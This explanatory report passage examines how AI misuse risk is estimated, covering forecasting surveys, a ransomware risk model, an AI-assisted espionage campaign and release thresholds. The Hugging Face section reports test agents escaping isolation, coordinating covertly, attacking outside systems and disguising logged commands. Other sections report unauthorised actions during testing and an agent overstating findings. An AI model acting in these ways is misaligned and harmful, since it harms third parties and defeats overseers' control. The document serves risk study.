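The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With so few people in each group, none of the differences was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples redrawn from the data.

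Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 percent or less and another quarter said 1 percent or more. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 percent. The difference between the two medians is small compared with the 200-fold range among the middle half of the forecasters, so most of the disagreement was probably about things other than the trial's result, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

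Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They made much larger cuts to their estimates of the chance that novices could complete a full procedure for making a virus. This makes sense, because the laboratory work is only one part of the path to an outbreak.

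The researchers then asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with 2026 models. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did (five times the internet group's rate), and 1.3 percent if half did. A fivefold increase in novices' success therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, and a tenfold increase roughly quadrupled it.

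These answers are about what one would expect if a third of the risk came from novices and rose in proportion to their success, while the rest stayed the same. If novices' success increased fivefold, their 0.1 points would become 0.5, for a total of 0.7 percent. If it increased tenfold, they would become 1.0, for a total of 1.2 percent. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, and medians rounded to a tenth of a point can't support much precision. But a split of this kind is reasonable, because laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people don't depend on what novices can do.

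On that reading, even a trial proving that novices would never succeed would remove only the novices' third of the estimated risk, while one showing a high success rate could multiply the total several times. If each outbreak killed 100,000 people, raising the annual risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would add 400 expected deaths a year.

Forecasters had other good reasons not to change their forecasts much after one result. The trial used mid-2025 models, while the forecasts were for 2028. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. Forecasters expected AI-assisted novices' success rate to reach 7 percent in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent by 2030. These estimates may be too low, since Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

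Forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign of growing consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial's results. Some of the convergence, and possibly some of the fall in the median, may have come from forecasters moving their estimates towards the group's.

### A ransomware calculation

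Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can fill in parts of the formula from records of past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, led the work, with co-authors from RAND, Cisco and elsewhere.

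In one of the nine scenarios, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through a known software flaw, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The first column of figures below gives the team's most likely values without AI, and the second gives values for attackers using the best AI of late 2025.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
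| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 |
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 82% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
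| Expected damage per year | $102 million | About $245 million |

Without AI, ten groups make a total of 2,000 attempts a year, of which 6.4 percent, or 128, succeed. Each success does $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million. Most of that is the cost of recovery, because only about 30 percent of victims pay the ransom.

Murray and colleagues published the $102 million total. The total with AI comes from multiplying their most likely values in the same way, keeping the four steps they did not re-estimate at their original values. Each factor in the second column is at most a quarter higher than in the first, but the total is 2.4 times as high. Modest help throughout an attack can therefore greatly increase harm, even if a model never removes the main bottleneck.

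The inputs are much less certain than they look in the table. To estimate the number of groups, the team started with roughly 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. It assumed that about 200 were the right size and that 40 percent of those 200 attacked companies like these. Of the groups that remained, it assumed that 40 percent both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of those got in through software flaws. This gives about ten groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. Varying only the number of groups across that range would move the total without AI from about $10 million to about $410 million.

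The team had three rough estimates of how many attempts each group makes a year (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200. To check the model, the team scaled its ransom payments up to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published figure of $813 million for 2024. This supports the general scale of the estimate, but several errors could cancel out and still give a plausible total.

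The effect of AI is harder to estimate because no data link a model's test score to a criminal's success rate. Murray and colleagues used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of questioning experts. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. Using two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, the researchers asked how likely the attackers would be to complete each step with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

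One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts. The AI column in the table also comes from these simulated experts, although human estimates exist for the scenario it shows. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

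To combine the ranges, the team ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor and multiplies them. With late-2025 AI, 90 percent of the simulated totals fell between $9 million and $1.75 billion. The most common total was about $103 million, well below the $245 million from multiplying the most likely values, because multiplying lopsided ranges produces many low totals and a few enormous ones. That $103 million is close to the $102 million for attacks without AI, but this does not show that AI makes no difference.

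Others have tried similar methods. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts about models that could help make self-spreading malicious programs. Their median estimate of annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, but the sample was small. The experts also disagreed about which release policy would reduce the risk most, so even if they had agreed on the damage, a developer would not have known what to do. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity's *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses phishing as a case study to explore how to set thresholds with Bayesian networks, the diagrams of linked probabilities that SaferAI also uses.

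### Is this just expert opinion in another form?

A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that it would be better to show experts the model and ask them directly how much damage it would do. Their answers could account for profitable attacks attracting more criminals, companies improving their defences and governments intervening, whereas SaferAI's formula holds defences constant and treats the factors as independent. The commenter also thought that agreement on narrow questions about each step could be misleading. If experts agree about each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, which the researchers have already decided by choosing the formula.

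The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be imagining different attacks. They cited a textbook on elicitation that describes studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers. A breakdown also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix, and it lets critics dispute particular numbers. But the modellers accepted that they might lose these gains when they combine the answers. They said they had not tested whether their method works better than asking the broad question directly, but hope to compare the two.

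Their main precedent is nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had concluded that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed from such minor events. The commenter thought the comparison made the cyber models look better than they are, because modelling a reactor adds far more to what experts already believe than multiplying a few guesses about criminals does.

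The commenter is right that the formula can't make the estimates more accurate than the opinions behind it. Even expert opinions can be unreliable, since the people with the most relevant expertise made the worst predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The formula still helps show which opinions matter. In the ransomware example, it shows that the number of criminal groups deserves more research than the chance of encrypting the files, which could hardly rise much above 80 percent.

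Murray and colleagues say that ideally researchers would measure AI's effect directly, in controlled trials comparing attackers' success with and without it, as Aguirre and colleagues have since done for less skilled attackers. But nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for such a trial, and a trial can't test an AI model that doesn't exist yet. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and they have yet to compare their risk models' predictions with records of real AI-assisted attacks.

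## Checking the estimate against wider evidence

Records of real attacks would be the most direct check on such estimates, but victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, let alone which model. Evaluators therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence from outside the original tests.

| Evidence | What it can correct | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests by independent bodies | Faults in the developer's set-up or marking | Similar stand-in tasks can repeat the same mistake |
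| Misuse found by monitoring | The belief that nobody would use the model this way | A developer sees only its own users, and catches only some of the misuse |
| Real incidents | Doubts about whether an ability works outside a test | Cases are few and unusual, with no comparison group |
| Professional use | Underestimates by testers with little time or poor tools | Professionals can check the model's work and don't have to hide |
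| Retests after release | Estimates that new tools or versions have overtaken | Changes of method make old and new results hard to compare |
| Absence of attacks | Predictions of frequent harm | Attacks may be rare, slow to prepare or unnoticed |

### Testing the model again

Independent tests can put rival companies' models on the same scale. AISI gave GPT-5.5 a set of 95 short hacking tasks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5's average pass rate on the expert-level tasks was 71.4 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch also reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and that no model had completed Cooling Tower, but AISI's May results superseded both findings.

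Outside testers may also notice behaviour that a score doesn't record. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unauthorised actions during AISI's tests, while looking for a way into a simulated network. AISI had not told the agents exactly how they could use the internet, which may have contributed to these actions.

After a release, a developer can compare its forecasts with what happens in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) checks its forecasts from simulated conversations by simulating the older GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual replies. The estimated rates of unsafe replies were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for the rarest kinds. But OpenAI couldn't check the forecasts it had made before GPT-5.5's release, because it had since changed the method. A developer that wants to learn from its old forecasts has to keep the old method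 running for a while.

Professional use shows whether a model can do real work, but professionals may get more out of it than an unskilled attacker because they can spot more of its mistakes. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from a hacking campaign, and METR had AI agents read much of the material in a separate investigation, though it said they were often unreliable. Defending may also be easier for a model than attacking. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so a security team's success with the model could make it seem more dangerous than it is.

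### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions.

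People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic wrote that its earlier evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but that the speed of the change in real attacks still stood out. But in AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from about the same time, had a time horizon of only 16 minutes. This seems hard to reconcile with an agent that worked for hours on a real attack.

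The two can be consistent, because a time horizon describes single tasks. The group's software split each attack into small tasks and gave them to many copies of Claude, and people checked the results. A model that is reliable only on short tasks can still be useful in such a system. An evaluator who tested only whether the model could complete a whole attack unaided would have underestimated the risk.

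The tests correctly showed that the models were unreliable. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into only 10 to 17 percent of its targets. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. The group could tolerate this unreliability because it was attacking many organisations at once and needed only a few successes.

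The campaign is much weaker evidence about uplift, because there was no comparison group and a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations without Claude. If the attackers would otherwise have done all of Claude's work themselves, and their time was the only limit, Claude would have let them run five to ten times as many operations. That estimate is probably too high, since some of Claude's work was wrong and some may have been unnecessary.

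It is also unclear how many similar campaigns went unnoticed. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and this group avoided detection at first by claiming to work for security companies doing defensive tests. If someone ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer would have a record of it.

Malpedia, an index of malicious software and the groups behind it, links 37 groups to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. If Anthropic catches half of the groups that misuse Claude, there were about 74, but if it catches one in ten, there were about 370. An increase in detected misuse is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic improved its detection after the 2025 campaign. If a developer goes from catching 10 percent of misuse to 20 percent, known cases double even if the amount of misuse stays the same.

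### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, when the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. No human attacker directed them. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they got round both restrictions.

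They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from one compromised server to high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

In its system card for GPT-5.6, published on 9 July, OpenAI rated the models High for cybersecurity but not Critical. It reported that in testing they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents were attacking what its technical report would later call "hardened production environments".

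This doesn't prove the rating was wrong. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an attack another agent had already worked out. It ran code on a server but failed to get wider access. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied small amounts of private data. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gave an updated version of the model the same High rating.

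The break-in exposed a gap in what the rating covers. When it announced GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI cautioned that benchmark-based thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. At Hugging Face, the danger came from a combination of two models and hundreds of agents. OpenAI explains that a model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Going by OpenAI's account of the break-in, the agents came close to this as a group, whatever each could have done alone.

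METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They reached milestones that METR thinks no agent could have reached alone. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the others.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5 percent took part in the attack. OpenAI had warned in its system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users asked, but still rarely did so. A low rate gives little reassurance if the few agents that misbehave can recruit others and share what they find. The usual calculation for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but these agents built on one another's work.

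OpenAI had some of this evidence before it published the system card, but such evidence can correct an estimate only if it reaches the people making the estimate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and agents getting internet access they should not have had. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI says the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

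The incident probably overstates the risk from ordinary use of a released model. The agents had reduced safeguards, and some had far more computation for reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI designed these experiments itself, after the incident. The result also doesn't apply to equally capable open-weight models run without those protections, and OpenAI expects such models soon.

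Perhaps nobody would have known which models were responsible without OpenAI's own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and knew that an AI agent system was behind the attack, but not which model powered it. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored. In its first statement, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but in its August report it said the model was a research prototype not intended for release. An evaluator who had relied on the first statement might have drawn the wrong conclusion about OpenAI's next product.

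METR's investigation was a partial check on OpenAI's account. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to the conclusions was removed. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, so even a detailed log can be wrong.

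OpenAI emphasises the agents' search for answers to the test, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This difference matters more for predicting when agents will misbehave again than for judging their ability, since both organisations agree on what the agents managed to do.

One dramatic case can't show how common such behaviour is. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants companies to log them systematically. Logs would be most useful if they also recorded how many agents ran without incident, so that researchers could calculate a rate.

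### Biology, where almost nothing has happened

Biology has no field evidence comparable to these two cases. Monitoring might reveal that someone asked a model about a virus, but not whether they tried the advice in a laboratory or whether it worked. Evaluators therefore often have to work out what they can infer from the absence of attacks.

Suppose there have been no mass-casualty biological attacks involving AI in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If such attacks occurred independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4*r*). This falls to 5 percent when *r* is 0.75. Four years without an attack therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three attacks every four years, which hardly anyone was predicting.

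Four years without a catastrophic outbreak are also weak evidence about the risks that forecasters do discuss. If the chance of an outbreak were 0.3 percent a year, the chance of four years without one would be 98.8 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would still be 88.5 percent. The latest models have been available for only a few months of those four years, and someone planning an attack might need longer than that to prepare it. Few people may want to carry one out, or existing safeguards may be stopping those who do.

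Cybercrime is common enough that counting successful attacks can reveal a change in risk. In the ransomware scenario in Murray and colleagues' model, criminals succeed 128 times a year without AI. That number would usually vary by chance between about 106 and 150, so a rise to 256 would be obvious within a year. Researchers would still have to find out whether AI had caused the rise, since a doubling in the number of criminals could have the same effect. In biology, by contrast, a doubling of the risk might not show up in the number of attacks for decades.

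Evidence from earlier in the process could help. DNA suppliers could report changes in the number and sophistication of suspicious orders, and laboratories could record whether experiments that follow AI advice succeed. Suspicious orders would provide information about intent as well as ability, but suppliers that never check their orders would have nothing to report. Legitimate laboratory work would provide many more cases, though the people doing it would be trained and have proper equipment.

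### Estimates that later evidence changed

Clear corrections to pre-release estimates are rare, partly because developers seldom make predictions precise enough to check. The table includes the best-documented cases and some where it is still unclear whether the estimate was wrong.

| Estimate | Later evidence | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would breach Zero Energy | Two models did so in every completed run | Too low |
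| OpenAI's tests found GPT-5.6 unable to complete attacks on hardened targets | A group that included GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke into Hugging Face | Too low for groups of agents; unclear for the model alone |
| Forecasters expected 27 percent of novices with AI to complete Active Site's core tasks | 5.2 percent did | Too high |
| OpenAI's simulated conversations suggested that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol handled self-harm worse | Trials with real users found no increase in bad replies | Possibly too high |

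The self-harm result concerns the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but it shows how hard it can be to decide which evidence to trust. In conversations designed to be difficult, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7 percent for the previous model. The decline was statistically significant, but OpenAI did not see it in online trials. The simulated conversations may have exaggerated the problem, or the online trials may have included too few difficult cases to reveal it. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

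Some estimates also change before release. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that it had. The August statement was consistent with this result, and it gave OpenAI a reason to prepare stronger safeguards while it was still uncertain.

Evaluators are more likely to discover that an estimate was too low than too high. If a developer underestimates a model, an incident may reveal the mistake. If it overestimates the model and adds safeguards, no incident follows, but the same would be true if the model were dangerous and the safeguards worked. For example, the absence of attacks can't show whether the strengthened biology safeguards of 2025 were necessary. A list of known errors will therefore tend to make developers look more prone to underestimating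 danger than they are.

### Combining the evidence

An evaluator can combine several pieces of evidence using Bayes' rule. The evaluator expresses their starting belief as odds, then multiplies those odds by each result's *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model doubles a novice's odds of completing some laboratory work, and an 80 percent chance that it makes no difference. The odds of this effect are then 1 to 4, or 0.25. The model does well on three question sets, and each result is three times as likely if the model has the effect as if it doesn't. If the three results are independent, the evaluator multiplies 0.25 by 3 three times and gets 6.75, which is a probability of 87 percent. If all three sets measure the same general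 ability, and the second and third results add no information, the evaluator should multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of 43 percent.

A trial with volunteers then finds no significant difference. If it had 36 percent power to detect a doubling, as Active Site's trial did, it would miss a real doubling 64 percent of the time. If the model made no difference, a trial with a 5 percent false-positive rate would get this result 95 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no effect is therefore 0.64 / 0.95, or about 0.67. With 90 percent power, it would be 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.11.

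| | Question sets counted three times | Question sets counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 20% | 20% |
| After the question sets | 87% | 43% |
| After a null trial with 36% power | 82% | 34% |
| After a null trial with 90% power instead | 42% | 7% |

In this case, how the evaluator counts the question sets affects the estimate more than the result of the weaker trial does. Even after seeing the stronger trial, an evaluator who had counted the question sets three times would hold about the same belief as one who had counted them once and seen no trial.

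Research on benchmark scores suggests that counting them once is closer to the truth. In Ai2's study, hazardous knowledge had a correlation of 0.89 with a measure of general ability. In Apollo Research's study, precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with a measure of general ability. If two tests had those correlations with the same general ability and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be 0.89 × 0.816, or about 0.73.

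Three tests with correlations of 0.73 count as about 1.2 independent tests under the formula for effective sample size. The evaluator would then multiply the odds by 3^1.2 and reach about 49 percent. This estimate is rough because these studies did not measure the relevant correlation, which is the one among models that help people equally. The example also allows for only two possibilities, whereas a real model might help a little. The ratio of 3 to 1 is a judgement, since researchers have compared few question sets with trial results.

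On the same assumptions, an equally good result on a fourth question set would raise the estimate from 49 to only 50 percent. An equally strong result from an independent source, such as a different kind of trial, would raise it to 74 percent.

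## Deciding on release with an uncertain estimate

A developer can't decide whether to release a model just from knowing that it has a 34 percent chance of being dangerous. Before 2025, developers seldom faced this problem, because their models failed most of the tests. They could argue that a model unable to help cause severe harm was safe to release, and parts of many release decisions still depend on that argument.

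### The inability argument

Engineers in other industries make such arguments in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case throughout a system's life.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, showed how a developer could write a safety case for hacking. The developer starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into claims narrow enough for test results to support. In their example, someone with technical knowledge but no hacking expertise wants to use the model to attack critical national infrastructure. As a proxy for this attack, the developer uses two sets of hacking challenges,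 one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. The model counts as unable to help if it can't raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer has to test at least the easiest kinds of attack, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind arguments like this. Testers must have considered every relevant route to harm and drawn out enough of the model's ability. A model that fails the stand-in task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. The model must in fact fail the tests, and it must stay incapable for as long as people can use it.

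Nobody can currently show that testers have considered every route to harm. Barnett and Thiergart, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this may be possible for human attackers if testers understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no way to do it for models acting on their own, which may notice routes that people miss. Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for unfamiliar attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. But they acknowledge that harm could happen before anyone responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together, a route that OpenAI's rating of a single model had not covered.

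The claim that failing the stand-in task rules out the dangerous one is also weak for hacking. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers split their work into pieces small enough for Claude to handle, so a model's failure at long tasks would not have stopped them. The claim is more plausible in biology, because someone has to do the laboratory work, although an attacker might pay for help. Goemans and colleagues add that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks their model does badly on, and suggest having outsiders check the choice.

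Whether testers have tried hard enough depends on the attacker. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a common kind of memory flaw. With a different scaffold, the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper bound on ability, and that failure alone isn't strong evidence of inability. That is too sweeping, because a failure after a serious effort, such as OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss, does make a dangerous ability less likely, even though it doesn't rule one out.

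For misuse, testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker would. This is realistic if the attacker is an amateur, but much less so if the attacker is a state, which may have private data on software flaws and could steal the weights.

A model can also become more useful after release as people build better tools for it. To extend the argument to their next model, developers have to assume that precursors will appear early enough to serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that nobody could rigorously justify this assumption, and Apollo Research's poor results with precursor tests have since supported their view.

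Doubts about each claim add up. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions could use probabilities. If an argument depends on five independent claims, each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, each claim would need to be about 99 percent likely. If one claim were false, the model might still be harmless, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

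The most obvious change since 2024 is that models now pass many of the tests. *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which AI Security Institute staff helped write, said that confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability should fall as its scores approach a threshold. Developers would then need to argue that their safeguards prevent misuse.

### When a developer can't rule out danger

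Developers began to make that change in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, against its use for weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

In Anthropic's trial on planning to acquire a biological weapon, the group with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for people using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for people using Opus 4. Anthropic calculated uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. It considered uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable, and thought five times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger.

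With eight to ten people in each group, this was a sensible reading. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift for Opus 4 would have exceeded 2.8. The upper limit of fivefold uplift was less sensible, because five times 25 percent is 125 percent, and no model could have reached that in this trial, however dangerous it was. A ratio can work as a threshold only if people without the model score low enough that a model could reach it.

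Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent counted towards ruling the capability out and a score above 80 percent counted towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 and 72 percent. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and below the threshold of 27. It also couldn't design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past suppliers' checks.

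Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virology tasks, so neither score ruled out the capability. Anthropic still released it without the extra protections, partly because experts found it about as capable as an older model that had not needed them. An inconclusive score on one test was therefore not enough for a "cannot rule out" finding, which depended on an overall judgement.

Anthropic also had practical reasons to act early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before they became essential and expected to improve them through use. The company kept open the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

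OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High in biology while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to High, and that several small improvements could together move a model over the threshold even if none looked important on its own.

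A version of the agent that didn't refuse requests did no better than earlier models at virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. But on ten hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts who tried the agent for several hours each thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, though it also made mistakes that could set them back by months. The evidence that the agent could help someone cause harm was therefore stronger for graduate students than for the novices named in OpenAI's threshold.

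Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Boaz Barak had publicly said releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI soon used almost the same wording about GPT-5, then extended the approach to cybersecurity. It had cleared GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, because it judged the model very capable but below High. OpenAI could no longer rule out High for the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, and added safeguards.

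OpenAI did not describe that uncertainty consistently. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards were the same under both descriptions, but the two would give an outsider very different ideas of the risk.

The table shows how some of the main decisions treated each company's two thresholds.

| Model | Field | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
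|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology | Treated as reached, without definitive evidence | Not treated as reached |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Treated as reached, because not ruled out | Not treated as reached |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cybersecurity | Reached | Reached |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Treated as reached | Not treated as reached |
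| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Reached | Not treated as reached |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, whereas in the earlier cases developers had only been in doubt. In biology, developers still use the inability argument, but now for the higher threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.2. These judgements are harder to check than the early ones because no public trial has tested whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist.

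### How likely is likely enough?

"Cannot rule out" leaves open how large a chance is worth acting on. A simple rule is that a precaution is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, *H* is the harm the precaution would prevent if the model were dangerous, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. The threshold for *p* is therefore *C*/*H*.

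Suppose precautions would lose a developer 1 unit of value and prevent a loss of 20 units if the model is dangerous. The developer should then take them whenever the probability of danger is above 5 percent. The evaluator in the earlier example estimated that probability at 34 percent after a weak trial and 7 percent after a strong one. Both estimates are above 5 percent, so the developer should take precautions in either case, and a trial that could only move the estimate between them would not change the decision.

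That evaluator's estimate before the trial was 43 percent. A null result would bring it below 5 percent only if the trial had more than 93 percent power, and Active Site's trial had 36 percent.

The strong trial would be useful if the precautions stopped only half as much harm, so that *H* was 10 and the cut-off was 10 percent. Without a trial, the developer would take precautions at a cost of 1. The trial, with 90 percent power, would have about a 59 percent chance of a null result, which would lower the estimate to 7 percent. The developer could then skip the precautions and accept an expected harm of about 0.73, saving 0.27. On average, the trial would save 0.59 × 0.27, or about 0.16. It would be worth running if it cost less than 16 percent as much as the precautions and the result arrived in time.

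The cut-off also depends on the precaution. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm of 30 without safeguards, such as filters on its answers, and 10 with them. If withholding the model altogether cost 6 more than adding safeguards, withholding would be worthwhile only if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 60 percent. At 34 percent, the developer should release it with safeguards.

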